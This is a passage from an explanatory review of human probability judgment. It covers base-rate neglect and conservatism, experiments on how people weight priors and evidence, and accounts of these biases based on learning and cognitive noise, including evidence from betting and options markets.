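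People also used the base rate more when the evidence was less specific. Bar-Hillel replaced the witness with the injured pedestrian, who had not seen the cab but had heard an intercom, which 80 per cent of Green cabs and 20 per cent of Blue cabs carried. The median answer was 48 per cent, close to the correct 41. In another problem, about two motors, one of which had caused 85 per cent of past breakdowns, the median was 40 per cent. But five problems with the same numbers and different stories had medians from 38 to 75 per cent, and in three of them the most common answer was still 80. A causal story gets more people to use the base rate, but they do not reliably use it correctly. Bar-Hillel also did not ask participants how relevant they found each item, so her account depends on readers sharing her intuitions about relevance.

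Krynski and Tenenbaum later made the stronger claim that people reason well with causal models but struggle with textbook problems because some of the statistics, such as a bare false-positive rate, have no obvious place in such a model. If the problem explains what causes the false positives, such as a harmless condition that looks the same on a scan, people should find it easier to weigh that explanation against the disease. Bar-Hillel's mixed results suggest that the content of the story matters at least as much as whether it is causal.

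### Does experience cure it?

The participants in these studies saw a puzzle once and never learned the answer. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, turned the cab problem into a task that students repeated 200 times. Of 100 projects, 15 were successes, and a test of each project gave the right result 80 per cent of the time. In each round the computer picked a project. Participants gave the probability of success for a positive result and for a negative one, then saw the actual result and whether the project had succeeded. A record of all past rounds stayed on the screen, and participants could earn $25 for accurate answers. (In the second hundred rounds, they answered only every tenth time.)

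Half of the 128 participants knew the base rate (15 per cent) and the test's accuracy (80 per cent), while the rest could learn only from the outcomes. In the first round, 56 per cent of the informed participants answered 80 per cent for a positive test and 20 per cent for a negative one, ignoring the base rate completely. Fewer than 5 per cent gave the Bayesian answers of 41 and 4 per cent.

The informed group's average answer for a positive test improved slowly, from 64 per cent in round 1 to 54 per cent in round 200, so they still thought success more likely than failure. The uninformed group did better, finishing at 46 per cent, which means that knowing the correct numbers had made people worse at the task. The difference came from the informed participants who had started at 80 and 20, since the others ended up with much the same beliefs as the uninformed group.

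Esponda and colleagues suspected that the people who neglected the base rate were too sure of themselves to learn, and they tested this with further groups.

| What participants had | Average answer for a positive test, round 200 |
|---|---|
| The two numbers | 54% |
| No numbers | 46% |
| The two numbers, and a message after round 1 if their answers were wrong | 43% |
| The two numbers, and a running table of how often positive tests meant success | 44% |
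| No numbers, and the same running table | 41% |

The message did not give the right answer, but it was enough to get people to learn from the outcomes. Those who had neglected the base rate now learned as well as everyone else, so they had been able to learn all along. In another version, participants could lock in their answers and stop responding to the outcomes. Only half of the informed participants watched more than 20 rounds before locking in, compared with 94 per cent of the uninformed.

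Esponda and colleagues conclude that mistakes last when they come from a wrong mental model, meaning an understanding of the problem that leaves out something important but still makes a person confident. Someone who is sure that an 80 per cent accurate test means an 80 per cent chance sees no reason to check, while someone who knows they are guessing does. The same thing happened in a voting game with no base rate. After 99 rounds, 57 per cent of the participants who knew the payoffs made the best choice, compared with 75 per cent of those who did not know them. When the experimenters described the options more confusingly, the informed participants became less confident and the gap between the groups almost disappeared.

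Some of the learning went beyond copying the observed frequencies. After a further stage, by the end of which almost everyone had reached roughly the right beliefs, both original groups received the numbers for a new problem, in which 95 per cent of projects were successes and the test was 85 per cent accurate. About 25 per cent of the originally informed group ignored the new base rate, compared with 47 per cent of the other group. But even the informed group, on average, gave a project that failed the test a 41 per cent chance of success, when the correct answer was 77 per cent. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes experience will correct the error in ordinary life, where feedback is rarely this plentiful or clear.

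### How general is it?

In 1988, Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank wrote that the central question had become when and why people neglect base rates, rather than whether they do. According to *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019), a 1996 review by the psychologist Jonathan Koehler found that people almost always use base rates to some extent, and that how much they use them depends on how the experimenter asks the question.

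The order of presentation can also matter. Benjamin and colleagues cite a repetition of the lawyer-engineer study in which both groups gave an average answer of 53 per cent when the base rate came first. When the description came first, the averages were 39 and 57 per cent, a d of about 0.43. Professionals working with familiar material do not ignore base rates entirely. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, a model of the radiologists' judgments fitted significantly worse when it left out the base rate.

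Koehler's criticism is a good objection to the claim, made famous by the cab problem, that people ignore base rates, but it does not show that they follow Bayes' rule. Benjamin's survey pooled 14 papers on bookbag-and-poker-chip experiments and estimated d, the weight people give the prior, at 0.61, where Bayes' rule requires 1. In the six papers that paid participants for accuracy, the estimate was 0.43. People in these experiments gave the prior roughly half the weight it should have, and there is no sign that payment made them more careful with it.

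Gigerenzer and Hoffrage attributed much of the neglect to percentages. They argued that people find these problems far easier in natural frequencies, which are the counts someone would build up by observing cases one at a time. In the cab problem, the witness says "Green" for 12 Green cabs and 17 Blue cabs. Someone with these two counts can divide 12 by 29 without thinking about the base rate, because the counts already contain it. The uninformed participants in Esponda and colleagues' study learned from experience of this kind and did well. According to Benjamin and colleagues, however, two reviews of the evidence found that frequencies reduce base-rate neglect without eliminating it. Among the informed participants who had the running table in front of them, 8 per cent began and ended at 80 and 20.

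Shavit argues that the 29 in that calculation is a second base rate. It measures how common the cue is (here, the witness saying "Green"), whereas the usual base rate measures how common the outcome is. A person who fails to divide by it will overrate cues just because they are common. Suppose one symptom appears in 24 patients, 18 of whom have a disease, and another appears in 8 patients, 6 of whom have it. Both predict the disease equally well, but the more common symptom may seem the better guide because it has coincided with the disease three times as often. Shavit's central prediction, which nobody has yet tested, is that an experimenter could change how much weight people give to one of these base rates without changing how much they give to the other.

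Another worry is that the classic problems usually combine a very low base rate with a fairly accurate test, which leaves most of the possible problems unexplored. Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, tested a much wider range and found neglect there too. But their participants fell into two groups, one that almost entirely ignored the base rate and another that almost entirely accounted for it. The informed participants in Esponda and colleagues' study had split similarly by round 200, with one cluster near 80 and 20 and another near the Bayesian answer.

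An average d may therefore describe nobody, just as an average c can when some people ignore the signal. Stengard and colleagues found that a Bayesian model best described the people who used the base rate, while a weighted sum of the given numbers best described those who neglected it. Juslin (2015), in *Controlled information integration and bayesian inference*, suggests that people might add because, with limited working memory, they consider one number at a time and adjust their estimate up or down. Under Bayes' rule, by contrast, the effect of each number depends on the others. For people who add, d may summarise their answers but misdescribe how they reached them.

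### What neglect does to beliefs over time

Benjamin and colleagues modeled someone who neglects the prior and keeps receiving evidence, using the weighted rule with c fixed at 1 and d below 1. They assume that each posterior becomes the prior for the next update, so the person discounts everything learned so far, not only the original base rate.

In the model, beliefs are too volatile and, on average, too moderate. Both can happen at once, as a single use of the screening test shows. In that example, the person with d = 0.5 went from 10 per cent to 57 per cent after a positive result and to 7.7 per cent after a negative one. Benjamin and colleagues measure movement by the squared change in belief. Since 26 per cent of results are positive, the average movement is 0.058 for the person who neglects the base rate, almost four times the Bayesian's 0.015.

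They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is zero for someone who is certain and highest at 50 per cent. Before the test it is 0.09. On average the test reduces it to 0.075 for the Bayesian but raises it to 0.116 for the other person. This person uses all of the new information but only part of the old, so their beliefs rest on less information than they should. Because they give new information full weight, their beliefs jump whenever some arrives.

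Supporting evidence can lower confidence. A negative result on the 60 per cent accurate test, for example, left the same person less sure of being healthy. Confidence in the favoured hypothesis falls whenever the likelihood ratio is smaller than the prior odds raised to the power 1 − d. Conservatism alone cannot produce this effect, because a person with d = 1 never becomes less confident after favourable evidence, however little weight they give it.

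There is some evidence that people update in the wrong direction. Griffin and Tversky told people that a coin had a 90 per cent chance of being biased towards heads (60:40) and otherwise had the opposite bias. Hearing that ten spins had produced six heads should have made people more confident that the coin favoured heads, but their median answer was 70 per cent. In one of Bar-Hillel's problems, eight of ten urns were mostly blue, and three of the four beads drawn from a random urn were blue. The most common answer was 75 per cent, below the base rate of 80, when the correct answer was 97. In a study by Esponda and colleagues, more than half of the informed participants began by giving a project a 20 per cent chance of success after it had failed a test, up from a base rate of 15.

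The evidence is weaker for signals that carry no information. In the model, even these signals should pull beliefs towards the middle, as Dick's description did. One experiment with beads found this effect even when participants saw an empty cup. A later experiment, closely based on it, found that irrelevant beads had no effect and that a mixed sample, whose beads cancelled out, made beliefs more extreme.

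To see why beliefs never settle, suppose someone draws chips from one of two equally likely bags, one with 80 per cent red chips and the other with 80 per cent blue. The table shows the probability that the chips come from the mostly red bag.

| Chip drawn | Bayesian | Person with d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Red | 94.1% | 88.9% |
| Red | 98.5% | 91.9% |
| Red | 99.6% | 93.1% |
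| Blue | 98.5% | 47.8% |
| Red | 99.6% | 79.3% |

A person with d = 0.5 is at 93 per cent after four red chips, and one blue chip then takes them below even odds. If the blue chip had come first, they would have ended at 92.5 per cent, whereas a Bayesian would reach the same probability in either order.

In log odds, the latest chip counts in full, the one before it counts d times as much, the one before that d² times, and so on. These weights never add up to more than 1/(1 − d), which here is 2. So this person never has more than two chips' worth of evidence, and no run of red chips can take them above odds of 4² to 1, a probability of 94 per cent. Their estimate keeps shifting with the last few draws, even after a sequence long enough to bring a Bayesian close to certainty.

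How much this ceiling matters in practice depends on d. In his survey, Benjamin estimated d at 0.88 across eight experiments where people updated repeatedly. At that value, people's confidence could reflect at most a little over eight chips' worth of evidence. The ceiling would be 99.999 per cent with these bags, so it would hardly matter, but about 97 per cent with 60:40 bags. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that no one has directly tested the assumption that each posterior becomes the next prior, though they cite two papers that contradict one alternative, in which people pool all the evidence and update once from their original prior. Forgetting could also make recent evidence count for more, but the person in their model remembers the earlier chips and gives them too little weight.

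More strangely, the model's answer depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Suppose the Blue cabs belong to two firms, and someone with d = 0 treats them as separate suspects. The witness's report has a probability of 0.8 if the cab was Green and 0.2 for each of the Blue firms, so this person gives Green a probability of 0.8/1.2, or 67 per cent, instead of the 80 per cent they would give if they treated the Blue cabs as one suspect. The Bayesian answer is 41 per cent either way. Benjamin and colleagues defend this feature because people's judgments do shift when someone splits up a possibility. In one experiment, people gave a 22 per cent chance that a car's failure to start had some cause other than the battery, fuel system or engine, and 44 per cent once the experimenters listed the other causes separately. But most such evidence comes from tasks that involve no updating, and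 researchers cannot use the model to predict someone's beliefs until they have decided which possibilities that person has in mind.

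## Can a person show both biases at once?

A person can show both biases at once by giving too little weight to both the prior and the evidence. Grether's rule allows this because it has a separate weight for each. If there were only one weight, the biases would contradict each other, since conservatism looks like relying too much on the prior and base-rate neglect looks like relying on it too little. Benjamin points out that researchers sometimes write as if only the weight of the evidence relative to the prior matters, when the size of each weight matters too. Someone with c = d = 0.5 balances the two correctly, but their odds are always the square root of the correct ones.

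### One person, four answers

In this example, one bag of chips is 70 per cent red, the other is 70 per cent blue, and a chip is drawn from one of them. The table shows how probable a person with c = 0.7 and d = 0.6 thinks it is that the chip came from the mostly red bag. The value of c is close to Benjamin's pooled estimate for a single chip, and the value of d is close to his pooled estimate for the prior.

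| Prior for the mostly red bag | Chip drawn | Bayesian answer | Answer with both biases | Movement compared with a Bayesian's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Red | 95.5% | 87.1% | In the wrong direction |
| 90% | Blue | 79.4% | 67.4% | Too far |
| 60% | Blue | 39.1% | 41.3% | Slightly too little |
| 50% | Red | 70.0% | 64.4% | Too little |

In the first row, the prior odds of 9 count as only 3.7, and the red chip's likelihood ratio of 2.33 counts as 1.8. Multiplying them gives odds of 6.8, or 87.1 per cent. Both errors move the answer towards 50 per cent, so this person becomes less confident after seeing evidence for what they already believed.

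When the chip is blue, the two errors have opposite effects. Underweighting the prior makes the person's answer too low, while underweighting the chip makes it too high. A prior of 90 per cent is far from 50 per cent, so underweighting it has the larger effect and the person over-updates. With a prior of 60 per cent that effect is much smaller, and the person slightly under-updates.

More generally, a person with both biases over-updates on a signal that conflicts with the prior when

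(1 − d) × ln(prior odds) > (1 − c) × ln(likelihood ratio)

where both the odds and the ratio are written as numbers above 1. For this person and a blue chip, the two sides are equal at a prior of about 65 per cent. There the errors cancel, and the person gives the correct answer of 45 per cent with both weights wrong.

This explains much of why the two bodies of research seemed to disagree. Most bookbag experiments were like the bottom row, where only conservatism can show, and the cab problem was like the second row, where neglect dominates. The same pair of weights can produce errors in both directions, but it doesn't fit every task. It gives an answer of 48 per cent to the cab problem, while the usual answer is 80 per cent.

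### The pooled estimates

To measure d, Benjamin needed problems with unequal priors, in which both weights affect the answer. Because c varies with the sample and the bags, he first used the problems with equal priors to estimate how people respond to different samples. For the problems with unequal priors, he then predicted the log odds people would have given based on the sample alone, subtracted these from their actual log odds, and attributed the remainder to the prior.

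| Type of task | Signal weight c | Prior weight d |
|---|---|---|
| One sample, all experiments | 0.20 | about 0.6 |
| One sample, paid for accuracy | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Repeated updating | 0.53 | 0.88 |

Both weights are below 1 in every row. In the first two rows, c comes from the equal-prior problems and, as before, mainly reflects the ones with extreme answers. The estimates of d for single samples have standard errors below 0.1, so they are unlikely to be below 1 by chance.

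Individual experiments vary much more than these averages suggest. In five of the seven bookbag experiments that varied the prior, people underused it, and in the other two they overused it. In the experiments with repeated updating, c ranged from 0.25 to 1.23 and d from 0.51 to 1.88. In one, by Möbius and colleagues, participants received hints about whether they had scored in the top half on an IQ test. They showed almost no base-rate neglect (d = 0.98) but were extremely conservative, with a c of 0.27 for good news and 0.17 for bad.

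Pooled results could come from some groups of people showing one bias and other groups showing the other. Griffin and Tversky's experiment with a biased coin gives more direct evidence, because we can estimate both weights from the same set of problems. When the prior probability that the coin favoured heads was 90 per cent, the median answer fell to 60 per cent after five heads in ten spins, 70 after six and 85 after seven. It rose above 90 only after eight or more heads.

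Five heads and five tails cancel, leaving only the prior, so an answer of 60 per cent implies a d of 0.18. With that value of d, the answers imply a c of 0.54 after six heads and 0.82 after seven. Both c and d are therefore below 1. The estimate of d may be too low, because people who judge samples by their proportions could take an even split as a reason to answer close to 50 per cent.

Benjamin thinks that people usually update too little, with three exceptions. They may update too much when the two bags have nearly the same mix, when the prior is extreme and the signal conflicts with it, or when the signal agrees with what they already think. The last exception comes from a separate bias, in which people give more weight to evidence that supports their current view. This bias works against base-rate neglect, which makes people respond too little to agreeing signals. Benjamin suspects that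 it dominates when the prior is close to 50:50 and that neglect dominates when the prior is extreme, but he knew of no experiment that had tested how the two interact.

Base-rate neglect alone can't explain most of the answers in a more recent experiment. If neglect were someone's only mistake, their answer would fall between the Bayesian one and the one that ignores the base rate. In *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024), 12 per cent of answers were Bayesian, 5 per cent ignored the base rate completely, 25 per cent fell in between and the other 57 per cent fell outside the range. Conservatism can produce answers outside the range, as in the third row of the first table, where an answer of 41.3 per cent is above the range of 30 to 39.1. Carelessness can also produce them, and we can't tell from these percentages how much each contributed.

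### Asking for a whole distribution

To test whether one person has both biases, we need to measure both of that person's weights. The usual way is to give the person many problems, which works only if the weights stay the same from one problem to the next. Howe and colleagues found a way to measure both weights with a single problem.

In their task, participants estimated what share of the chips in a bag were red. They adjusted eleven bars, one for each possible share from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, to show how probable they thought each share was. Everyone then saw four red chips and one blue.

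A full distribution contains information that its average leaves out. Suppose two people both expect a third of the chips to be red. One thinks the bag is almost entirely one colour, probably blue, while the other thinks it is a mixture with somewhat more blue. If both follow Bayes' rule, drawing one red chip raises the first person's estimate above 70 per cent but the second's only to 43 per cent. Someone who knew only their starting estimates might wrongly conclude that the first had overreacted.

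The shape of a person's posterior also helps to separate the two biases. Suppose someone draws five chips and four are red, which suggests a red share of 80 per cent. If their prior peaks at 50 per cent and they use it fully, their posterior should peak below 80 or have a second peak. If they ignore the prior, as in base-rate neglect, the posterior has a single peak at 80. Conservatism mainly makes the peak flatter and wider, because the person treats five chips as if they were, say, three.

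Howe and colleagues fitted two numbers to each person's drawing, the signal weight c and the share of the stated prior in a blend of that prior and a flat one. A share of 0 means the person ignored the stated prior, and 1 means they used all of it. This share and the exponent d both measure base-rate neglect, but they adjust the prior differently. For example, if a prior gives 90 per cent to one of two hypotheses, a share of 0.5 reduces that to 70 per cent, while d = 0.5 reduces it to 75 per cent.

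They ran three experiments online. In the first, participants drew their own prior. In the second, some participants saw a prior that peaked at 80 per cent red, supposedly drawn by an earlier participant. The third compared people who drew their own prior with people who received the average of the priors drawn in the first experiment. The table gives the results after five chips.

| Source of the prior | People | Ignored it (share below 0.1) | Used nearly all of it (share above 0.9) | Conservative (c below 1) |
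|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own, first experiment | 107 | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Supplied, peak at 80% red | 121 | 39% | 3% | 39% |
| Own, third experiment | 128 | 44% | 23% | 52% |
| Supplied, average of others' priors | 133 | 26% | 41% | 71% |

The bottom two rows are the cleanest comparison because the priors were nearly the same on average. People made more use of a prior when someone else supplied it than when they had drawn it themselves a minute earlier, and they were also more often conservative. They seem to pay less attention to the evidence when they pay more to the prior.

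But Howe and colleagues found no sign of a trade-off between individuals. They had expected people who neglected the prior to give more weight to the chips. The correlations between the two measures ranged from −0.04 to 0.18, and none was statistically significant. They infer that separate mental processes determine the two weights. That inference may be too strong, because each estimate comes from a single drawing, and errors in the drawings could hide a modest relationship, though they would be less likely to hide a strong one.

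If the two measures are unrelated, roughly a quarter of the people in the first experiment would have had both biases, since about half ignored their prior and about half were conservative. Counting everyone who used less than 90 per cent of their prior raises the estimate to about 40 per cent.

Not all of this neglect was a serious mistake. Many people knew nothing about the bag, and the average prior was almost flat, with a small bump at 50:50. Someone who ignores an almost flat prior loses very little information. People may also have been less sure of their priors than their drawings implied, a possibility that Howe and colleagues do not rule out. They had some reason to doubt the supplied priors too, which came from a stranger who had done the same task. The prior that peaked at 80 per cent is the least useful for separating the biases, because the chips also pointed to 80 per cent.

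The differences between people are harder to explain away. In the first and third experiments, most people either ignored the prior or used nearly all of it, with few in between, much like the two groups Stengard and colleagues found. In every condition, some people gave the chips too little weight and others gave them too much.

### Urns and taxis

Studies of these biases usually change the story and the amount of evidence together. Participants in bookbag experiments tend to see several chips, whereas the cab problem has one witness. In *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context* (2025), Kopp reports an experiment that varied the two separately. Each of 48 participants, nearly all of them students at the University of Konstanz, solved 12 problems with the same structure. The problems involved either balls from an urn or witnesses to a taxi accident, and gave either one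 signal or three that agreed. They presented the numbers as either probabilities or relative frequencies. On average, the base rate was 15 per cent and a signal was 77.5 per cent accurate.

| Problem | Correct answer | Average answers |
|---|---|---|
| Urn, one ball | 38% | 38–44% |
| Urn, three balls | 88% | 36–41% |
| Taxis, one witness | 38% | 60–77% |
| Taxis, three witnesses | 88% | 71–84% |

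With one signal, people neglected the base rate in the taxi problems but were about right, on average, in the urn problems. Conservatism appeared in the urn problems only when people saw three balls, because the extra two did not change the average answer. Part of the usual contrast between urns and taxis may therefore come from the number of signals.

The answers to the three-witness problems look fairly accurate, probably because two biases partly cancel. A person who ignored the base rate and gave each witness full weight would say 98 per cent. People who ignored the base rate but answered 84 per cent or less must also have underweighted the witnesses, perhaps by averaging them as Bar-Hillel's participants did.

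Kopp found no benefit from two supposed remedies. The first, relative frequencies, raised the answers slightly, which moved them further from the correct answer in the one-witness problems. This is only weak evidence against Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, because they recommended raw counts, which have the base rate built into them, unlike relative frequencies. The second was a causal base rate, which gave each company's share of drivers in hit-and-run accidents instead of its share of taxis. Tversky and Kahneman had found a clear improvement with a similar change.

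The study is small, and its data date from May 1988, when Kopp collected them for a diploma thesis. The participants also worked through a dozen versions of one problem in a single sitting, which may have encouraged them to settle into a routine. Again, the accurate average after one ball does not mean that most people were accurate, because some answered close to the 15 per cent base rate and others close to the correct posterior.

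Kopp attributes the results to competition for attention between the prior and the evidence. In this model, the weights c and d add up to 1, and the type of problem determines how people divide their attention. They attend more to the prior in urn problems, where the randomness is obvious, and more to the evidence when it comes from a convincing eyewitness. The model would explain why both weights are usually below 1, the value each has in Bayesian updating.

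The model fits Kopp's own urn problems poorly, though. The average answers after one ball imply a d of about 0.54 and a c of 0.46, which would put the answer after three balls at 68 per cent, but people said about 39. The weights must therefore depend on the amount of evidence as well as the story. The model also implies that anyone with a low d has a high c, and Howe and colleagues found no such pattern. Kopp offers a more general version in which c and d can add up to anything from 1 to 2, but that version is little more than Grether's rule with limits on the weights.

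### Learning which source to trust

In 2020, Dasgupta and colleagues proposed that people focus on one source of information in urn problems and the other in witness problems because they learn how to weight information from problems they have met before. Working out every answer from scratch takes a lot of effort, so the mind learns shortcuts from the features of a problem to a plausible answer. Researchers call this amortised inference, because the effort of learning a shortcut is spread over many later uses. A system with limited capacity can't learn a good shortcut for every possible problem, so it learns ones that work well on the problems it usually meets.

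Suppose someone has always dealt with base rates between 45 and 55 per cent and evidence that is 90 per cent accurate. Ignoring the base rate then causes very little error. At a base rate of 55 per cent, the correct answer after a positive signal is 92 per cent, and ignoring the base rate gives 90. But if this person then faces a base rate of 10 per cent and a positive signal that is only 60 per cent accurate, the correct answer is 14 per cent, and ignoring the base rate gives 60.

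With the opposite experience, the person would become conservative. If base rates are usually around 5 per cent and signals are only 55 per cent accurate, a positive signal should raise the probability from 5 to 6 per cent. A person who ignored such signals would make only small errors, but would make larger ones if they also ignored a more accurate signal.

The theory therefore predicts that an experimenter can create either bias through training. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (Gershman, 2022) describes a test by Dasgupta and colleagues, who repeatedly gave people problems in which the evidence was highly informative and the base rates were not. The participants learned to ignore the base rates, and then made errors on new problems in which the base rates were highly informative. Gershman concludes that people learn how to make inferences rather than applying one fixed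 procedure to every problem.

This is better evidence than a correlation between people's experience and their answers, because the experimenters controlled the training. It fits Esponda and colleagues' finding that people were less likely to ignore the base rate in a new problem after they had learned from 200 rounds of feedback that their first answers were wrong. Gershman adds that the theory would explain why people have trouble with implausible numbers. A base rate of 50 per cent for pneumonia, for example, is unlike anything they have come across.

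The theory is much harder to test on people who have had no training in the laboratory. To predict their weights, a researcher would need to know which problems they had met before, and without that knowledge the theory can fit almost any result. Training experiments can show that experience can change the weights, but not that it produced the weights people had before training. If people differed mainly in which source they had learned from experience to trust, those who neglected the prior should also have used the evidence more. Howe and colleagues' data lack that correlation, which is a difficulty for this theory too, unless people also differ in how much information of either kind they can handle.

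### What an explanation has to reproduce

A successful explanation must produce average weights below 1 for both the prior and the evidence, which rules out any account in which people simply favour one over the other. It must also let the weights change with the task, because people gave less weight to each ball when there were three of them and more weight to a prior when someone else supplied it. Differences between individuals are the hardest to explain. In the same task, some people ignore the prior and others use nearly all of it, and how someone treats the prior is little help in predicting how they will treat the evidence. A theory that traces both biases to a single cause therefore has to explain why, in the one set of experiments that measured both in each person, people who showed more of one bias did not tend to show more of the other.

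## Can noise in the mind explain both biases?

Cognitive noise is random error in how a person perceives, recalls or combines quantities. Someone whose impressions are unreliable does better by not trusting them fully, and this caution shifts their answers in a predictable direction, even though the random errors themselves should cancel out. If people allow for noise in both the prior and the evidence, they could end up underweighting both.

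### How random error becomes a bias

Suppose someone guesses the weight of parcels by lifting them. The parcels average 10 kilograms with a standard deviation of 2, and the person's impressions have a random error with the same standard deviation. One parcel feels like 14 kilograms. Parcels that heavy are rare, so this one is probably lighter than it feels, and the best guess is 12.

To derive this number, let x be the true weight, m the average weight and v the variance of the weights. The impression r equals x plus an error with mean zero and variance n. If weights and errors are both normally distributed, Bayes' rule picks out as most probable the x that minimises

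(x − m)²/v + (r − x)²/n

The first term penalises unusual weights and the second penalises large errors. Setting the derivative to zero gives

best estimate = w × r + (1 − w) × m, where w = v/(v + n)

Both variances are 4 here, so w is 0.5 and the guess falls halfway between 14 and 10. The errors average zero, so the average guess for parcels that really weigh x is w × x + (1 − w) × m. The average guess is 12 for 14-kilogram parcels and 8 for 6-kilogram parcels.

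This person overestimates light parcels and underestimates heavy ones, yet nobody with the same impressions could do better overall. Taking every impression at face value would give an average squared error of 4. Shifting the guesses towards 10 kilograms, the default, halves that error. The noisier the impressions are, the closer the guesses come to the default.

### Misjudging the strength of a signal

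People often know which way a piece of news should move their beliefs but not how far. A good poll raises a candidate's chances, for example, but it is hard to tell by how much. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) builds a theory of updating on this observation. A signal's strength, S, is the size of its log likelihood ratio, which is ln(α/(1 − α)) for a signal with accuracy α. In this theory, a person gets the direction right, perceives S with some error, and adjusts their estimate of it towards a typical strength.

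If strengths and errors both follow log-normal distributions, the parcel formula applies to the logarithm of S. Converting back from logarithms turns it into a power function:

average perceived strength = k × S^b

The exponent b is the weight w from the parcel example, so it lies below 1, and k depends mainly on the default strength. Dividing k × S^b by S gives the signal weight, c = k × S^(b − 1), which falls as signals get stronger. Augenblick and colleagues note in an earlier draft that psychologists have long used power functions to describe how people perceive physical quantities. The main prediction does not depend on this formula. They prove under much weaker assumptions that people overweight signals below a single threshold strength and underweight signals above it.

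In their first experiment, 500 people online saw one card from one of two equally likely decks and gave the probability that it came from each. The green deck had more spades and the purple deck had more diamonds. The mix of suits varied, so the accuracy of a single card as a signal of the deck ranged from 50.5 to 95.3 per cent. Each deck had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the exact accuracy hard to work out.

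The estimates were b = 0.76 and k = 0.88. A card with an accuracy of 55 per cent has a strength of 0.20, and the formula gives a perceived strength of 0.88 × 0.20^0.76, or 0.26. The average person therefore acts as if the card were 56.5 per cent accurate, which is a signal weight of 1.3. A card with an accuracy of 90 per cent has a strength of 2.20 but a perceived strength of only 1.60, which gives an answer of 83 per cent and a weight of 0.73. The average person overweights cards with an accuracy below about 64 per cent and underweights cards with a higher accuracy. For the weakest cards, participants acted as if the signal were more than twice as strong as it was.

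This helps explain why conservatism dominated the bookbag literature, because accuracy was never below 60 per cent in the papers from Benjamin's survey where people received one signal from mirror-image bags. It also fits his findings that c falls as accuracy rises and that people update too much when two bags have nearly the same mix.

Augenblick and colleagues then ran two more experiments with 500 participants each. In one, they varied the prior by adding decks, so that the green deck had a probability of a half, a third or a quarter. In the other, they gave basketball fans a team's starting probability of winning, and the fans judged its chance of winning after a series of made and missed shots. The benchmark was a statistical website's calculator based on past games.

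| Experiment | b | k | Accuracy at which c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, equal priors | 0.76 | 0.88 | 64% |
| Cards, varied priors | 0.61 | 0.89 | 68% |
| Basketball | 0.41 | 0.40 | 55% |

A basket matters more to the result in the last quarter than in the first. The fans understood this but underestimated the difference, giving first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the proper weight and fourth-quarter shots less than two thirds of it. Nobody in the basketball experiment had to do arithmetic with stated probabilities, which suggests that the pattern isn't just a reaction to something like a maths test.

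If noise causes the pattern, people with noisier impressions should show more of it, and by several measures they did. The pattern was stronger among people whose signal weights varied more from question to question, among people who did worse on a short reasoning test, and in the early rounds, before participants had much practice. It was also somewhat stronger among people who said they were unsure of their answers, but that result fell just short of statistical significance.

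When the two decks were identical and the card meant nothing, 96 per cent of participants answered exactly 50 per cent. This is evidence against another possible explanation for over-updating on weak signals, one that doesn't involve noise, which is that participants felt they ought to change their answer whenever they saw a card. The draft also gives evidence that people misjudge the strength of the signal, not just the probabilities in the question. When the two decks were not mirror images, a card with a probability close to 50 per cent in one of them had no systematic effect on how people updated.

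### A test on bettors and investors

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the correct probability that a team will win given everything the bettors have seen. Augenblick and colleagues get around this by using a property of Bayesian beliefs. A Bayesian cannot expect their belief to move in a particular direction, because they would already have moved it. They should therefore change their mind a lot only when they are learning a lot. Specifically, the average squared change in a Bayesian's belief equals the average fall in their uncertainty, where uncertainty is p(1 − p) and p is the probability they assign to the event.

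In the screening test, for example, the two were equal for the Bayesian, while the beliefs of the person with d = 0.5 moved much further and that person became less certain on average. An observer could detect the error from a long series of these beliefs, without knowing the prior or the test's accuracy.

When people overweight signals, their beliefs tend to move too much for the amount of uncertainty resolved, and when they underweight signals, too little. Augenblick and colleagues used the time left until the outcome to tell weak signals from strong ones, because news usually has little bearing on an outcome that is months or hours away and much more on one that is about to be settled.

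Their betting data came from Betfair, an exchange where people bet against each other during games. They used more than five million prices from about 260,000 games in five sports. In every sport, the probabilities implied by these prices moved too much early in the game and too little near the end. In basketball, the switch came around the end of the third quarter, close to where the fans in the experiment had switched.

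They found the same pattern in options on the S&P 500 share index from 1996 to 2018. Option prices imply a probability for each range of future values of the index. These probabilities moved back and forth months before the options expired, when uncertainty was hardly falling. About ten trading days before expiry, the relationship reversed.

To test this formally, they regressed average movement on the average fall in uncertainty. A Bayesian market would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of zero. The intercepts were all positive, and the slopes ranged from 0.81 to 0.95 in the sports data. For options, the slope was 0.68, or 0.73 after adjusting for investors' dislike of risk. Simulated games in which beliefs followed the estimates from the first card experiment produced the same crossover.

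The market evidence supports the noise account less strongly than the experiments do, because prices combine the beliefs and preferences of many traders, and time is only a stand-in for signal strength. Base-rate neglect also tends to create excess movement, so it could explain some of the early volatility, but it does not easily explain why prices later move too little.

### Noise in the prior

So far the noise has affected only the signal. Noise can produce base-rate neglect only if it also affects the person's impression of the prior. The economist Michael Woodford has developed several models in which the mind represents quantities imprecisely because precision takes effort. In one, developed with Rava Azeredo da Silveira, a person has to work from a noisy internal reading of what they already believe.

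The parcel formula applies directly. Let x be the log of the prior odds, and let the default be zero, which means even odds. The best estimate is then w times the impression, so on average the person uses w × ln(prior odds), and the prior weight d equals w. If the noise is as variable as the priors themselves, d is 0.5. The same reasoning about a noisy log likelihood ratio, again with a default of zero, gives a signal weight c below 1. Adding the two estimates together gives Grether's rule with both weights below 1. (A full treatment makes a further small correction, because uncertainty about the odds also makes the best probability more moderate.)

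*The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* (Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues, 2022) tested this model on 267 people in two online studies. Participants saw eight beads drawn one at a time from a mostly blue or a mostly green box, and gave a probability before the first bead and after each one. The two colors were mixed 51:49, 60:40 or 90:10. Many sequences came in pairs with the beads in opposite orders, so a Bayesian would end both sequences in a pair with the same belief.

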